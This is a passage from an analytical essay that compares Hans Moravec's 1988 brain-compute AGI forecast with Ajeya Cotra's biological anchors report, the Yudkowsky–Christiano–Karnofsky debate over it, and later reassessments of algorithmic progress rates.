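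The dates from Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg also fall close to 2028, but they add little independent support because all three relied on the same exponential curve. Kurzweil's charts owed a good deal to Moravec, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a recent interview with Moravec, and Legg's argument came through Kurzweil. If the curve had flattened in 2005, all of them would have failed. Hindsight also affects which forecasts people cite. People remember Simon's forecast because it failed, and many now go back to Moravec because he looks right. Nobody has drawn up a list of brain-compute forecasts in advance and scored all of them.

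### How the 1988 forecast stands in late 2026

If AGI means the full range of human abilities, including physical ones, it hasn't arrived, and Moravec's earlier date is a little over a year away. Some current forecasts are very close to that date. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, to begin in 2027. That estimate follows recent progress in automating AI research, but it comes from a single group. Surveyed researchers have been slower to shorten their forecasts. A 2023 repeat of the researcher survey still gave 2047, although that was 13 years earlier than the 2022 result.

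Moravec's forecast has done better on intellectual work than on robots, his own field, where he was decades too early. In *Mind Children* he expected reasoning to advance ahead of perception and movement, and so far it has. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, observes that language models write, code and reason well but remain physically incompetent. In Platt's 1995 *Wired* profile, *Superhumanism*, Moravec predicted universal robots capable of complex operations by 2010. He now owns a robot vacuum cleaner that he says is the first to do what he expected of such machines in the 1980s.

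After years of refusing interviews, Moravec agreed to one in the spring of 2026, for *New York* magazine. Gwern prepared questions for it with the help of AI models, and called the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate". As Huxiu retells the conversation, Moravec, now 77, thinks AI is broadly on the course he projected and won't take much longer. He doesn't take much credit for his foresight, and says that people sometimes get lucky.

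Moravec also admits that he made a large mistake in expecting an advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed for particular abilities, with its motives written into the code. Geoffrey Hinton was developing modern neural networks on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec didn't take them seriously. He thought they copied a structure that nobody understood, and he compared them to the bamboo control towers of a cargo cult. He was astonished when networks that had learned from data passed the Turing test. Huxiu points out that critics had used much the same reasoning against Moravec, who also proposed to match the brain without a theory of how it thinks.

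One question GPT-5.5 Pro drafted for Gwern was which part of the forecast had been right and which had been right by accident. Moravec was right, against McCarthy and most of the field, that the computers of the 1970s were far too weak for AI and that much more computing power would make it possible. The neural networks he dismissed are strong evidence for this, since they did little of note until people could train them on fast hardware.

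Moravec was wrong about how AI would get its computing power. He thought human-level machines would have to wait for cheap hardware. Companies now train their leading models on machines that cost far more than the supercomputers he had ruled out, then spread the cost by serving each model to millions of people, which he hadn't considered for supercomputers. Personal computers also improved more slowly after 1999 than he had assumed, which should have delayed AI, but companies spent vastly more on single machines than he thought sensible, which brought it forward. If AGI does arrive around 2028, his date will be accurate largely because these two errors canceled out.

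## What the exchange means for Cotra's biological anchors report

Moravec estimated the computing speed needed to run a mind, while Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI if it were built with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford that much. Her report grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Christiano. Cotra says the conclusions are her own, but Christiano was defending a kind of forecast that he had helped to develop.

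### From a brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put the brain at about 10^15 ops/s, a hundred times Moravec's 1988 figure. She put the model at 10^16, because the network designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain's. Next she estimated its parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Typical networks do 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they run. Judging by how fast people talk, read and react, a model working at human speed would run 0.1 to 10 times a second. This allows anything from 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. Cotra chose about 30, which gives

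10^16 ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10^14 parameters,

slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger networks need more training data, so the training compute is

F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the model's operations per second, P is the number of parameters, and K and α describe how the data needed grows with P. H is the horizon length, roughly how long the model has to act before it can learn whether it did well. For a customer-service model, H might be a few minutes at most, and less for the part of the job that consists of writing sensible English. For abilities that natural selection shaped over whole generations, it might be years. A year is about 30 million seconds, so going from a one-second horizon to a one-year horizon multiplies the training compute by 30 million. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

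The table lists Cotra's six anchors with rounded medians. The medians for the lifetime and neural network anchors appear in a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety center.

| Anchor | Assumption | Training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | training resembles one person's growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
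| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | training repeats the computation of evolving brains | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that 2020 methods would fail with any amount of computation. Overall, Cotra thought there was about an even chance that 10^35 operations would be enough. She then lowered the requirement each year to account for better algorithms, and compared it with what the largest project could buy as budgets grew and hardware got cheaper. According to Astral Codex Ten, this gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. She released the report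 as a draft and described its numbers as "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*.

### What a lifetime of computation buys

Moravec's brain figure converts easily into a training total. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^13 ops/s performs

10^13 × 10^9 = 10^22 operations

by the age of thirty. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, or ten of these lifetimes, and it was nowhere near AGI. Training compute for the largest models has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. If that pace held, a leading model of 2026 took about 2 × 10^26 operations, or 20,000 lifetimes.

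Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, takes the lifetime in Cotra's lifetime anchor to run from birth to age 32. At her estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the brain, that comes to 10^24 operations, so training a 2026 model would have used about 200 times as many. Her median for the anchor is 10,000 times higher than the 10^24 total, which allows for machines that learn much less efficiently than children.

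In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the Open Philanthropy character says that leaving out the computing power needed for training was an obvious mistake, and suggests that Moravec and the teenage Yudkowsky missed it because they wanted AI soon. Yudkowsky answers that it only looks obvious to people who grew up with deep learning, because in 1988 people wrote a chess program, ran it, and it played chess. But Moravec did expect training to need far more computing power than running, as his factory supercomputers show. Shulman also thought the dialogue made a straw man of Moravec on this point.

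### Thirty years, again

Yudkowsky's most quoted objection to Cotra is Platt's law, which says that AI forecasts tend to put strong AI thirty years away. Her 2020 report fit this pattern, with a median close to 2050. He suggested that the model had so many adjustable inputs that it had ended up producing the number that sounds reasonable.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He pointed out that his own median was 40 years away, while several people who had used the same report had medians of 15 years or less. A commenter then fitted a line to past AI predictions, and it put AI more than 30 years out. After the commenter dropped predictions later than 2100, the median was 25 years. Platt's law, which says that forecasts put AI 30 years away whenever they are made, is therefore rather loose. Karnofsky would have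 accepted the milder complaint that "a few decades" is a suspiciously familiar answer. But he thought it had been a good answer for the past few decades, and he found Moravec's forecast impressive.

Karnofsky's main reply was that Cotra's calculation works better as an upper bound on the arrival date of transformative AI than as an estimate of it. If training a brain-sized network would produce transformative AI, then such AI should arrive by the time somebody can afford that training, and finding a cheaper method could only bring the date forward. Cotra had made this argument herself. She expected the model to give too high a probability for years as near as 2025, because data and testing could cause delays, and too low a probability for 2075, because people would probably have found another route by then. She thought these biases roughly canceled, and treated the output as a central estimate.

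Christiano also answered the comparison with the brain's 20 watts. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI got steadily better with more power, if machines showed insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and if no better measure were available. Unlike watts, computation came close to meeting those conditions. This is a good reply because it gives a reason for choosing computation that doesn't depend on having an exact figure for the brain's computation.

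The bound fails if the brain-sized network wouldn't work at all, and Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. The Open Philanthropy character then points out that if the method might not work, the real requirement could be higher than Cotra's, so Yudkowsky can't consistently say that her date is predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes "there's some justice to that" and separates two claims. The first is that Cotra's estimate is very little evidence about when AGI will come, and the second is that her dates are too late according to his own model. These claims are consistent, but the second now depends on a model that he didn't set out and for which he declined to give a median year.

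### Keeping the framework and changing the weights

Shulman, who wanted forecasters to focus on hardware, defended the report for narrowing the range of plausible compute requirements. The evolution anchor makes enormous requirements like Hanson's unlikely, and a brain smaller than an insect's is unlikely to be an AGI. He suggested spreading probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude in between, so that the chance of AGI in a given year depends on how many of them the field crosses that year. Budgets were rising quickly in 2021, so much of the probability fell in the next decade or so, with less per year afterward if growth slowed. His version of the method therefore gave earlier dates than Cotra's median.

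Kokotajlo also thought Cotra's median was too late, but he considered her framework the best available. Yudkowsky had suggested that anyone who insists on using biology should at least use two anchors, the computation used by evolution and the computation used by one brain, and watch the requirement move from the first toward the second as knowledge grows. Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's model already did this. In the comments under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he said that nothing in the model forced people to put much weight on brain-sized networks. When he used it, he ignored the six anchors and entered his own probabilities for each amount of computation. He argued that people need some distribution of this kind to decide things like whether to go to graduate school.

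adamShimi objected that this only moves the problem. Whoever picks the new weights still needs evidence about how much computation AGI takes, and he saw none in the thread. His objection applies to any confident median. It matters less for Shulman's argument, which needs only rough limits and a growth rate.

### Go, GPT-2 and chess

Cotra assumed in her model that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a fixed task every two to three years. At 2.5 years per halving, ten-year-old methods should need 2^(10/2.5) = 16 times as much computation as current ones.

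Yudkowsky checked this against two cases. AlphaGo beat a top professional at Go in 2016, so the methods of 2006 should have reached professional level with 8 to 16 times its computation. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, used the Transformer, a network design from 2017, so older designs should have matched it with about twice the computation. He found both implications absurd. In 2006 researchers had barely begun to train networks more than a few layers deep and had no standard way to turn much more computing power into better results. The winning entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. Yudkowsky left the Open Philanthropy character's answer blank because he couldn't predict it.

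Christiano commissioned a programmer called Hippke to measure how well old and new chess programs play with different amounts of computation. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a strong program from about twenty years later that doesn't use a neural network. Modern software would have won the 1995 title with about 50 times less computation. Modern hardware would have cut the winner's computing costs by well over a factor of 1,000. By this measure, hardware contributed several times as much as software, and better software halved the computation needed every three and a half years, which is slower than Cotra assumed.

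The result reverses if the target is the strength of a 2015 program. Christiano acknowledged that "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". This is Yudkowsky's point about Go. A rate of improvement measured on tasks old programs could already do is a poor guide to gains on tasks they couldn't do.

### The number that failed

Cotra took her rate from that kind of measurement. Her main source measured how much computation it took to train an image-recognition network to match AlexNet, the best one of 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Christiano also told her that an older study of six fields was consistent with halvings every 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate than her main source found because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark, but not at transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on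 this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in 2026. He thinks it correctly predicted that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and that it came close on budgets and hardware prices. But he no longer finds its date in the 2050s plausible, and he attributes the error to its estimate of algorithmic progress. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones.

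Alexander relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared the rates in Cotra's report and a later model with Epoch's estimates. In the table, "effective compute" means computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The figure of 2.8 follows from the other two assumed rates.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
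| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

With a threefold gain per year, the compute needed for a given result halves about every seven and a half months. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap between the two forecasts of effective compute. Even the unadjusted AlexNet rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been far too slow.

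Cotra's 10^35 operations is twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's 10^23. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover that gap in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold would cover it in 12. Her own median was later still because she expected spending growth to slow eventually. At Epoch's rates, a leading 2026 model is equivalent to about 10^29 operations with 2020 methods, which is past the lifetime anchor but about three orders of magnitude short of the short-horizon network.

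Tom Davidson's 2023 model extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. When Crox put Epoch's rates into Davidson's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both Davidson's model and a later one from Epoch use Cotra's method to estimate the training compute for AGI.

The choice of anchors mattered much less. Alexander reports that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Cotra's horizon describes the feedback in training, and a model trained on quick feedback may still manage long tasks. AI's success at tasks that take people seconds therefore doesn't rule out the shortest horizon, though Alexander says it does. No one has yet trained a model with as much effective compute as her short-horizon anchor requires.

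This correction makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Crox had five years of data that Cotra lacked, and the 2030 date matches what many people now expect, not an observed outcome. Yudkowsky had predicted that somebody in 2040 would look back and say everything since 2020 had been on trend, but that nobody in 2020 could know which trend that person would pick. The error was also in human knowledge, the one of his three factors that he said nobody could graph, and Epoch has graphed it only after the fact.

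Cotra's ranges should have covered more uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, criticized the model for using single values instead of distributions for important rates. The model gave only a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, so an arrival around 2030 would fall in the earliest tenth of its probability distribution.

### Yudkowsky's guess about GPT

Yudkowsky made one guess about current technology. He mostly suspected that a model with the exact GPT design, enlarged to what Cotra considered human size and trained in the usual way, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3 and behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better".

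Read literally, the guess is still untested, because nobody has trained a network of that design with 3 × 10^14 parameters. The best evidence for it is GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it was released in early 2025. It was only modestly better than its predecessor, and smaller models trained to reason at length before answering beat it at mathematics. Leading models have since far surpassed GPT-4, but they combine larger networks with this kind of reasoning. Many also use mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network at a time. Yudkowsky had given these as an example of a technique that could make Cotra's numbers wrong, though he didn't expect it to succeed.

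But Yudkowsky also used the guess to argue that Cotra's calculation couldn't even serve as an upper bound, and that argument has held up less well. The changes came within deep learning, more computation kept producing better models, and the additions reduced the computation needed, which is consistent with Karnofsky's argument. Alexander counts the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a real break in the trend, but too small to be the new paradigm he understood Yudkowsky to be predicting. Yudkowsky could reply, as he argued in 2021, that even a modest improvement would make the calculation wrong if it reduced the computation needed faster than Cotra assumed. Better algorithms did reduce it much faster. Yudkowsky was therefore right that Cotra's date was too late, though largely wrong that the existing approach would soon stop producing progress.

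### How much of Moravec's record carries over

Moravec's record supports part of Cotra's method. Moravec and Cotra both assumed that computing power limits what AI can do and that it grows regularly enough to extrapolate. These assumptions have held up well, and Shulman's argument depends on little else.

Christiano's defense of Moravec's brain figure doesn't support Cotra's training estimate. Her 10^35 operations are 10^13 times the lifetime total implied by Moravec's figure, and almost all of that factor comes from assumptions about data, horizons and the efficiency of learning that Moravec never made. Even if a brain ran at exactly 10^13 ops/s, her estimate could still be wrong by many orders of magnitude in either direction.

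Moravec's earlier date for human-level machines was 2028. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2052 for transformative AI, which she moved to 2040 in 2022. The targets differ somewhat, but if both arrive together before 2040, Moravec's 1988 forecast will have been closer than Cotra's 2020 one, although she had 32 more years of evidence and a far more careful model. In that case, Christiano's claim that forecasts of this kind had done relatively well could be true of Moravec's forecast even though the report Yudkowsky was attacking missed by more than a decade.
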